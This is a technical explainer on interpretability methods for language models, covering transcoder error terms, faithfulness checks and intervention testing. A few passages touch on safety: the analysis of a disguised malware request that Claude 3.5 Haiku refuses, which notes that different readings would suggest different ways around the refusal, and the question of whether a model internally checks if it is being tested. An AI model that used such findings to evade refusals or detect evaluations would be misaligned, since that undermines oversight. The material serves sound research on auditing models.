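Consider a graph with a single feature F. The output takes 0.7 of its input from F and 0.3 from an error node. F takes 0.6 of its input from an input token and 0.4 from another error node. The only complete path runs from the token through F to the output, so

$$R = 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42, \qquad C = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.66.$$

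Completeness is higher because it gives credit for tracing the output to F, even though 40% of F's own input is unexplained.

On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer test model continues with "telephone", the two kinds of transcoder compare as follows:

| Transcoders (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

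Shi and colleagues quote these as general results for the two methods, but Ameisen and colleagues list them next to example graphs for this one prompt. Their averages over a larger set of prompts show the same pattern, with the biggest improvement coming from the switch to cross-layer transcoders.

The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores, probably because of path length. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 80% of the influence remains after one step and 64% after two. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the replacement scores in the table. So the cross-layer transcoder's better replacement score may come mostly from its shorter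 paths, which are an advantage only if the original network doesn't take the missing steps.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explain only 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, while the one for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The networks and prompts differ, so these figures don't show which transcoder is better. But a transcoder can evidently get a good replacement score with a mediocre reconstruction, so researchers should report both.

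Using absolute values can also hide an important error. Suppose a node receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. The features supply 95% of the total by absolute value, but the node's net input is 2, and half of that comes from the error. If the node becomes active only above 1.5, it is active only because of the error. Researchers should therefore also look at the signed contributions for any node that matters to the conclusion.

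The scores of a full graph also overstate the quality of the simplified version that people read. When Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default settings, and to 0.58 with 27. They did not score the hand-drawn diagrams made from such graphs, because the diagrams deliberately omit dull but necessary features, such as one that recognises a sum as a maths problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of both scores that give credit only to features in a labelled group. A published diagram should come with scores of this kind, since its readers see only the labelled groups.

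These scores don't measure $\Delta e$. The transcoder that computed $\text{ReLU}(x)$ would have no error at $x = 1$, so it would not lower them, even though its predictions for negative $x$ are wrong. The scores measure how much of the output is unexplained on this prompt, but not how well the explained part predicts the effects of an intervention.

### What the errors contain

A graph with many error terms would be incomplete but not misleading if the errors were random noise. Most research on this question concerns sparse autoencoders, whose errors may differ from those of transcoders. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction harmed a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did. Later researchers showed that the difference disappears when the reconstruction is compared with changes that point from one real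 activation towards another. The errors seem to lie in directions that real activations use, while most random directions probably have little effect on a network's output.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the errors have structure. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several open language models and tried to predict each error from the autoencoder's input with only a linear formula. The formula explained 70 to 95% of the variation in the size of the errors. It explained 15 to 72% of the variation in the errors themselves, depending on the autoencoder.

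"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" splits a sparse autoencoder's error into a part that can be linearly predicted from the autoencoder's input and a part that can't. It suggests that the predictable part includes features the autoencoder has not yet learned, and that some of the unpredictable part comes from the autoencoder itself. A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and had less readable features than one trained on the predictable part. Each part harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so researchers can't dismiss either as harmless.

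Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, adding features shrank the predictable part of the error but left the rest about the same. If transcoders behave similarly, training a bigger one will improve the average graph but may do little for the prompts with the largest errors.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Qwen-3 models had to continue sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number that follows. The graphs often contained a feature for that number when it was 1, but less often when it was larger. The models may represent small numbers in a special way, or the transcoders may have missed the features for larger ones. If error nodes have more influence when the answer is 7 than when it is 1, missing features become the more likely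 explanation.

Marks and colleagues, whose experiments Shi and colleagues summarise, found that the errors can be essential to a task. They used sparse autoencoders to trace how language models make a verb agree with its subject. In a small model, a circuit of about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, but removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing the error terms from the attention and MLP layers did less damage, which is mildly reassuring for transcoders because they replace only MLP layers.

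Removing an error term can do damage either because the term carried information the task needs or because the resulting activations are unlike any the network normally produces. Researchers can distinguish these cases by swapping error terms between prompts. In the Dallas example, they could insert the error terms from the matching prompt about Oakland. If "Sacramento" became more likely, the error terms would contain information about the state or its capital.

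Even a small error can contain something important. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two parts, one of which held only about 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this small part for the same part of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the large part. A transcoder with an error of 10% could miss such a small part completely, though the experiment did not test whether transcoders do.

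Large errors limit what a researcher can conclude from a graph. In the graph for the disguised malware request, error nodes covered the scrambled words, but there were still features for refusal at the point where Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply begins. A researcher could report that these features were active, but could not say whether the model had recognised the word "passwords", understood the request as a whole, or only reacted to the odd spelling. This matters for safety because each possibility suggests a different way around the refusal.

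### Omissions that leave no error node

A graph can have a replacement score near 1 and still omit the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model chose B, and the graph traced this choice to a feature that is active just after the label "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They suspect that the features direct the model's attention to the right option.

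The frozen attention patterns cause this omission. If a position gives the share $a_j$ of its attention to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the information found there, it receives $\sum_j a_j v_j$. After an intervention, this changes by

$$\sum_j a_j\,\Delta v_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta a_j\,(v_j + \Delta v_j).$$

The local replacement model includes only the left-hand sum. Suppose the final position gives 80% of its attention to option B, which pushes the answer "B" with strength 1, and the other positions contribute nothing. The total push is 0.8. If suppressing the correct-answer features lowers that share to 30%, the push falls to 0.3. The local replacement model keeps the share at 80%, so it predicts no change.

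Frozen attention can also make an input look irrelevant. When the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think it mattered mainly by affecting where the model attended. Most of their interventions also froze the original network's attention patterns, so those tests couldn't reveal this omission. Testing whether attention matters requires letting the patterns change.

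Graphs normally leave out inactive features as well, although a feature's inactivity can cause an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that the names of well-known people suppress. In a hypothetical case, one of these features receives +4 by default and −6 from a feature for famous people, for a total of −2. Its activation is then zero, so neither the feature nor the suppression that allowed the model to answer appears in the graph. If the famous-person feature were inactive, the "can't answer" feature would become active and the model might decline to answer.

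Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but there are millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by pairing prompts about a known name, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, such as "Michael Batkin", and keeping only the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active.

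A wrong label does not affect the scores either. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature as being for any sum that ends in 5, when it was only for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Nobody can check a feature labelled "harmful request" on every case.

### When to withhold a conclusion

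Ameisen and colleagues use the two scores to compare methods and to flag prompts on which their own method does badly, but they don't set a passing score. How much influence can safely pass through the error terms depends on the claim being made.

A path should be called the main cause of an output only if it carries more influence than all the errors combined. Otherwise, the errors could contain a stronger path. In the small graph above, the path through F carries 42% of the influence and the errors carry 58%, so a researcher may report that F contributed but should not call it the main cause. On the "telephone" prompt, errors carry 39% of the influence in the cross-layer graph, so a main path would need to carry nearly two thirds of the rest. The per-layer graph can't support calling any path the main cause, because its features together carry only 37%.

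A claim about what activated a node depends more on the errors feeding into that node than on the average error over the whole graph. A graph could have a good replacement score even though one refusal feature receives most of its input from error nodes, if that feature has little influence on the output. Researchers should report the share of input that comes from errors for every node named in their conclusion, and should not claim to explain what activated a node when errors supply most of its input.

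Error terms matter most when the claim is that a mechanism is absent. If a graph contains no feature for detecting a test, but error terms carry 5% of the influence, the missing mechanism could be in that 5%. Even with a very high score, it is still necessary to plant a known mechanism and check that the method finds it.

A prediction about an intervention depends on $\Delta e$, the change in the error. Researchers should withhold the prediction if $\Delta e$ is about as large as the predicted change, or if nobody has measured $\Delta e$ for interventions of that kind and size. In the $|x|$ example, a successful test at 0.5 would not have revealed the failure at −1.

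Withholding conclusions also changes which prompts a study covers. Errors tend to be largest on unusual text, so a study that discards every low-scoring graph will contain mostly ordinary prompts. Researchers should set their limits before they look at the graphs, then report how many prompts they excluded and what those prompts had in common. If most of the excluded prompts were disguised or misspelled requests, the study supports no conclusion about how the network handles such requests.

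## Checking that the replacement uses the same mechanism

Error terms show where a transcoder's outputs are wrong, but not whether it computes its correct outputs the same way the network does. Similarly, a sorted pack of cards doesn't show whether someone sorted it by inserting each card in its place or by repeatedly picking out the lowest. A mechanistically faithful surrogate has to take the same steps as the original network. Ameisen and colleagues tried to encourage this by training on varied text and matching the original at every layer, but they say they can't guarantee it and have to check afterwards.

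*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) says the problem became serious when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain. A poor description may be hard to use, but it doesn't imply anything about how the network produced those activations. Researchers use a transcoder to explain the computation itself, and that explanation can be false.

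### A memorised data point

Olah built a very small example. The original network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns one feature for each number's positive values and another for its negative values, which is the mechanism the original network uses.

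He then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear over and over. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants. This feature activates on $p$ and outputs $p$. The features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they stayed off when the input was $p$. The network itself has no special treatment of $p$, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

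The sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$, which takes one active feature, over the faithful solution, which takes three. Olah found that the product of $p$'s frequency and the penalty's strength determines whether a memorisation feature forms, so researchers who raise the penalty to get a more readable surrogate also raise the risk of a false one. Ordinary training text is full of repeated passages, such as software licences and website notices. Language models memorise some of these too, and in those cases a memorisation feature is correct, so finding one in a transcoder doesn't show whether the network has it.

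A test on $p$ would not expose the problem, because with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ the feature's activation on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$ and the output is exactly right. But if the first number drops to 0.5, the network outputs $(0.5, 1, 1)$ for the first three numbers, while the memorised feature alone gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. A researcher studying the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the first number affects the second and third outputs.

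### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in output $i$ for a small change in input $j$. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three numbers are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the transcoder's training loss:

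$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

Here the difference is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal, although the outputs are identical. Calculating the whole table for every token would be far too expensive, since a layer with 2,560 inputs and outputs has about 6.5 million entries. But for a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1,

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2.$$

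It is enough to nudge both layers' inputs in a few random directions and compare the responses. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three numbers were still slightly inaccurate.

A transcoder can satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful. Suppose a feature has an encoder weight of 100, a constant of −99.999 and a decoder weight of 0.01. At $x = 1$ its activation is 0.001, so it adds almost nothing to the output and incurs very little sparsity penalty, but it adds 1 to the slope. Olah reports that a penalty closer to a count of active features helps.

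Matching the original network's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable either. If the network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will have one strong direction for that concept and nine weak ones that are side effects of the sharing. A transcoder with the same Jacobian would have to copy those side effects.

Slopes also describe only small changes. The earlier transcoder that computed $\text{ReLU}(x)$ instead of $|x|$ has the right slope at $x = 1$ but gives the wrong output at $x = -1$. Olah asks readers to treat his note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and the note contains no test on a language model.

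### A skipped step

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, which Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated with a network they built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

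$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a and b differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If c and d differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer has one neuron, which checks that both conditions hold:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

A cross-layer transcoder was trained on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. It used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four each activated when one of the XORs was false.

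The replacement's attribution graph would show no second step, even though the network needs its second-layer neuron to compute the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network learned both steps, and its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

It is easy to write down a one-step circuit of this kind. The feature $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ equals 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar features cover the other true cases, and the sum of all four is always the right answer. But this shallow circuit and the network behave differently once someone tampers with them:

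| Test | Network's answer | Shallow circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same input, with $e$ changed from 1 to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 2, b = c = d = −1 | 1 | 0 |

The second test is an intervention, which has no effect on the shallow circuit because that circuit never uses $e$. The third test is an input from outside the training range.

### Why extra decoders are nearly free

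The shortcut lowers the sparsity penalty because one cross-layer feature that writes to many layers is penalized less than a separate feature for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a feature's decoders into one long vector and penalize its length. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of $N$ layers, that vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, whereas the decoder lengths of $N$ separate features would sum to $N$.

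The tanh function increases the relative advantage of using one feature for several layers instead of a separate feature for each. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. Writing to four layers doubles the length of its decoder vector and raises the penalty to $\tanh(4) \approx 1.00$, whereas adding three more features, one for each of the other layers, would add 2.89. In designs that limit the number of active features and don't penalize decoders, the extra decoders don't count toward the limit.

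Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer's decoder separately, which would remove the $\sqrt{N}$ discount, but they had not tested this when they described it. In an online discussion of their work, one commenter reported that trying something similar on Qwen-3 made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. We would expect a small effect if the tanh function causes most of the discount.

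### Do real transcoders skip steps?

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a real language model, so evidence that a replacement uses the same one is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer.

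They also ran 60 prompts through two existing sets of transcoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one per-layer and one cross-layer. With the per-layer set, features at every depth contributed about equally to the model's top answer, but with the cross-layer set, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

We would expect both results if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but a faithful one might produce them too. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge features that repeat from layer to layer, which also moves activity towards the early layers. The Gemma comparison is also weaker because the two sets came from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of the contrast.

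Their most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, this prediction comes from one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs in general. The graph suggests that the model uses its ordinary grammar and adds a memorised correction. In the cross-layer graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features for individual words in the first two layers, as if the model had simply memorised the passage.

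The features for present-tense verbs do not seem to be specific to the licence. They activated at the expected place in 11 of 20 newly generated prompts containing lists of such verbs and in none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder. They acknowledge that the per-layer transcoder could still be the one in error, since a model might really recite a licence from memory. But a researcher with only one of the two graphs would have no reason to doubt it, and the two lead to different predictions about what happens if someone edits the licence.

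### Does the route matter if the answer is right?

One commenter argued that faithfulness is really about unfamiliar inputs, and asked for cases in which the surrogate and the network give different answers. Lange agreed that this was a useful test but called faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, so the test could not distinguish them. The commenter replied that he cared about a wrong mechanism only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

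Whether a surrogate needs to use the same mechanism as the original model depends on what the surrogate is for. If it is only for predicting the model's answers, and both multiply perfectly, it doesn't matter that one uses repeated addition and the other uses the school method. The difference matters to someone who plans to change the model, because suppressing a feature that tracks a running total would ruin repeated addition but might leave the school method unharmed. Most safety uses of attribution graphs depend on the mechanism in this way, since they usually aim to find something to monitor or remove.

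Another commenter asked whether a single-layer circuit could be faithful in this task, and thought the licence example showed only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange replied that a single step can't faithfully describe a network that takes two, and that the training loss pushes cross-layer transcoders to miss features of this kind. The hand-built network supports his claim about the training loss, but how often that loss leads to false graphs of large models is still unknown.

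### Jacobian alignment in trained transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of the original mechanism in public transcoders and in others they trained themselves. They separated neuron features from the rest. A neuron feature's encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron in the original layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in most of the tests. These features usually make up a small part of a transcoder, but they activate so often that they can account for more than half of all feature activations in late layers.

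To compare slopes, they used a measure from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two tables of slopes, each treated as one long list:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},\, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F}.$$

For Olah's memorised feature at $p$, this is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3) \approx 0.58$. For a transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found about 0.3. Neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, and all the other features together gave about 0.05.

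A score of 0.3 is less alarming than it looks, because a sparse transcoder can't reach 1. With $k$ active features, its Jacobian can respond to at most $k$ independent directions. The highest possible alignment is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}},$$

where the $\sigma$ values measure how strongly the original layer responds in each direction, from largest to smallest. If a layer responded equally in 100 directions, a transcoder with 25 active features could score at most 0.5. A fairer comparison is with an equal number of the layer's most active neurons, which in late layers scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

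The result for neuron features partly follows from their weights, since a feature that copies a neuron's weights also copies much of its slope. The other features' low score is more informative, because they could have matched the layer by representing combinations of neurons and mostly did not. Some of them are still fairly easy to interpret. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", the best-matching transcoder feature was specific to the phrase in about 76% of cases, compared with almost none for single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such features.

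Making transcoders bigger may not improve their alignment. In the 18-layer test model, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that alignment seemed to get worse as transcoders grew, even though larger ones reconstruct better. Their alternative replaces each feature with a small linear map, which can respond in many directions at once, and it had higher alignment for the same number of active parts. Some of that gain must come from the higher maximum alignment possible with these maps, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary.

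### Features that recur when training is repeated

Training a transcoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a feature reflects something in the network, it should appear again with another seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in their seed, on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original feature's.

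Most features did not recur. In a pair with about a million features each, only 22,000 did. This is close to 20,480, the total from counting each of the layer's 10,240 neurons twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. The recurring features accounted for less than 14% of all activations. In most pairs, more than half of the recurring features were neuron features.

These were TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features on each token. The picture changes with JumpReLU, which most public transcoders use:

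| Transcoder (262,144 features) | Recurring features | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21,000 | 14,000 |
| TopK, second training program | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| JumpReLU | 67,000 | 13,000 |

At least 54,000 of the recurring JumpReLU features match no neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. Their summary that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the network is a fair description of TopK transcoders, but it goes beyond their evidence on JumpReLU features.

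The third check measured how far each feature had moved from its random starting point. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended up almost unrelated to their starting directions, with a median cosine similarity near 0. The median for the other features was 0.48. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the other features had kept a good part of their starting direction. In the one JumpReLU transcoder whose starting point had been saved, most features in use had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

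Shabalin and Piotrowski also initialized some transcoders with the directions of the network's own neurons. The share of features with an encoder similar to a neuron's (above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, while the final loss changed little. The loss evidently doesn't determine many of these directions, so the resemblance between a transcoder initialized this way and the neurons isn't evidence of what it learned in training.

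The study covers base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text. It measures only slopes, so it does not test whether the transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions. It also provides little evidence about cross-layer transcoders. In the two that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons less. They read this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but these features may also resemble neurons less because each one combines the work of several layers.

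### Networks with known parts

None of these tests uses a realistic network whose mechanism is known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. This forces neurons to specialise. For example, one responds to words about planning and another to words about loud noises. Each MLP output is the sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure a transcoder is meant to recover.

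They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer, with the same number of features as the layer and the same number active, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly. It left only 1% of the variance unexplained, but the average cosine similarity between a true output vector and the nearest one in the transcoder was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465.

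An average of 0.709 could mean that every vector is somewhat wrong or that most are right and some are missing. An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that some are missing. They trained new MLPs to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with as many neurons as the original left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and matched 73% of the original's neurons. A copy an eighth of the size left 15% unexplained and matched fewer than 1%. The copies tended to match the most strongly active neurons, which matter most to the loss. A mechanism for a rare kind of request would therefore be among the last that a transcoder learned, and could be missing even if the overall reconstruction were excellent.

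Some unmatched neurons were still represented by a combination of neurons in the copy, so counting matches understates what a surrogate captures. The five-layer model is also weak evidence about larger models. Korznikov and colleagues say that its neurons represent concrete things, such as characters and simple story conventions, and that it cannot reason abstractly.

### The case for transcoders

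Olah points out that a transcoder has limited room to use a different mechanism from the original network, because it has to predict the correct output of each layer using a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same contents in memory after every step would almost have to be the same program.

This is a good argument for per-layer transcoders and a weaker one for cross-layer ones. Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder matched both layers on every input but skipped the second step, because nothing required it to calculate the second layer's output from that layer's input. A per-layer transcoder could also have built the same lookup table, one layer later, because the second layer in their network still receives a, b, c and d alongside the first layer's results, but it happened not to.

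Shorter graphs are also an advantage because they are easier to read and less fragile. Ameisen and colleagues gave their test model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contained a path of seven consecutive features all representing Copenhagen, while the cross-layer graph merged them into features at the first layer. If a per-layer transcoder lacks just one of the seven, the path breaks and nobody can trace it back to the input.

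But the merging also hid an interaction between features. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their transcoder is unfaithful here if the same interaction occurs in the original model. The omission hardly matters for the claim that the model connects Copenhagen with Denmark, but one like it would matter a great deal for a claim that a model goes straight from a request to an answer, with no intermediate step that assesses whether someone is testing it.

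Olah distinguishes such failures of faithfulness from failures of simplicity, which only make a surrogate harder to work with. Transcoders describe addition with many narrow features, such as the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, although other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them by simple transformations. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call the narrow description accurate in a sense but inefficient. Researchers can rely on it for the sums it covers, but it would be a poor basis for explaining how the model handles numbers in general.

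### Four checks to run

None of these checks is sufficient alone. The two toy models give an idea of what each would catch:

| Check | Memorised data point | Skipped step |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with another seed | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Compare types of surrogate | Missed if both types memorise it | Found by the per-layer version |
| Compare Jacobians | Found at the repeated input | Found at the second layer |
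| Use a network with a known mechanism | Found if its data contain repeats | Found if it works in several steps |

Retraining with another seed is the simplest check, though for a large transcoder it doubles the training compute. Researchers should keep everything else the same and look for the particular features named in their conclusion, because an average over millions of features barely reflects those few. They should also rebuild the attribution graph with the second transcoder, since two features with different weights may play the same part. The conclusion should not rest on a feature or path that disappears. Reappearance is only weak support, because the training loss favours both the memorised point and the skipped step, so both errors would probably return with every seed.

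To compare types of surrogate, researchers can build graphs for the same prompts from per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and the network's own most active neurons. The transcoders should share their training text and have similar numbers of active features, or the comparison will mostly reflect how they were trained. A cross-layer transcoder is suspect if it has almost no active features in a layer whose neurons the network clearly needs. When two graphs disagree about a step, as with the MIT licence, that step is worth testing on the original network.

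In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) build another type of replacement by splitting a network's weights into small pieces that add up to the real weights. On any input, a few pieces must be enough to produce the output, and removing any combination of the others must leave the output intact, even if the combination is chosen to do as much damage as possible. The training therefore includes a test of mechanism. So far they have applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, where they report a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieve.

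Researchers should measure Jacobian alignment at each layer, on the tokens that the conclusion is about, and report it beside the highest possible score and the score of the most active neurons. To check a single claim, such as that a "Texas" feature activates "say Austin", nudging the input of each layer between them in the "Texas" direction and comparing the responses of the original layer and the transcoder is more efficient than using random nudges. With a cross-layer transcoder, the comparison has to use the slopes of a layer's output with respect to that layer's own input. In the XOR network, when the answer is true, the second layer's slope is 1 for each of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, while all four slopes are 0 in the transcoder that skips the step.

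The last check is to train the same kind of transcoder, with the same settings, on a network whose mechanism is known. This test network should contain whatever the conclusion depends on. If researchers want to claim that a model answers in one step, they should first show that their method finds two steps in a network that takes two. If they study a passage that appears many times in the training text, the test network's data should also include repeated passages. A method that passes on a small network may still fail on a large one.

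## Testing the claim by intervening on the original network

To test whether a claim holds in the original network, researchers have to change something inside that network and see whether it responds as the surrogate predicts. The swap that changed the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" was a test of this kind. Such tests are easy to run badly, and most of the common mistakes make a claim look better supported than it is.

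### Writing down the prediction

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In their graph, one path works out the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. The graph implied only that suppressing the features for a number ending in 6, or those for a number ending in 9, would change the last digit of the answer and not the tens digit. Both interventions had this effect. Suppressing the features for 6 changed the output from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for 9 changed it to 91. The 98 also fits a more specific explanation, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, as if a second 9 had replaced the missing 6. But by that logic the second intervention should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. A researcher who decides what counts as success after seeing the answers could report the 98 as support for this explanation and leave out the 91.

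The prediction should specify in advance which features to change and at which token. It should also specify which later features and outputs should respond, in which direction and roughly how much, and what should stay the same. When the 18-layer test model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball", one path in its graph starts from his name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer but a smaller one on the features of the other path, as expected if the two run in parallel.

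### Choosing the intervention

One way to edit a feature is to multiply its activation by a number $M$. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature, a negative $M$ pushes the network the opposite way, and an $M$ above 1 amplifies the feature. Removal comes closest to testing whether the network uses the feature, but it often has little visible effect, so Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative values. For one feature in the acronym task, $M = -1$ barely changed the answer, while $M = -5$ had a clear effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so an edit has to overcompensate. That is plausible, but a strong enough push could change the answer even if the feature normally did nothing.

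Removing or amplifying a feature can falsely confirm a claim. Almost any damage to a network lowers the probability of the right answer, so a drop in the probability of "Austin" is weak evidence that the "Texas" feature led to that answer. A switch to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence. Amplifying a feature that directly promotes a word will make the model produce that word if the amplification is strong enough, whatever the feature normally does.

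Researchers also have to choose which layers to hold fixed. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers. Adding its contribution at each one as the network runs can count the same effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose a range of layers, calculate the edited MLP outputs in that range once, and hold them there, so the network responds freely only after the range. Recalculating the features within the range instead captures more of the edit's effects but lets errors build up.

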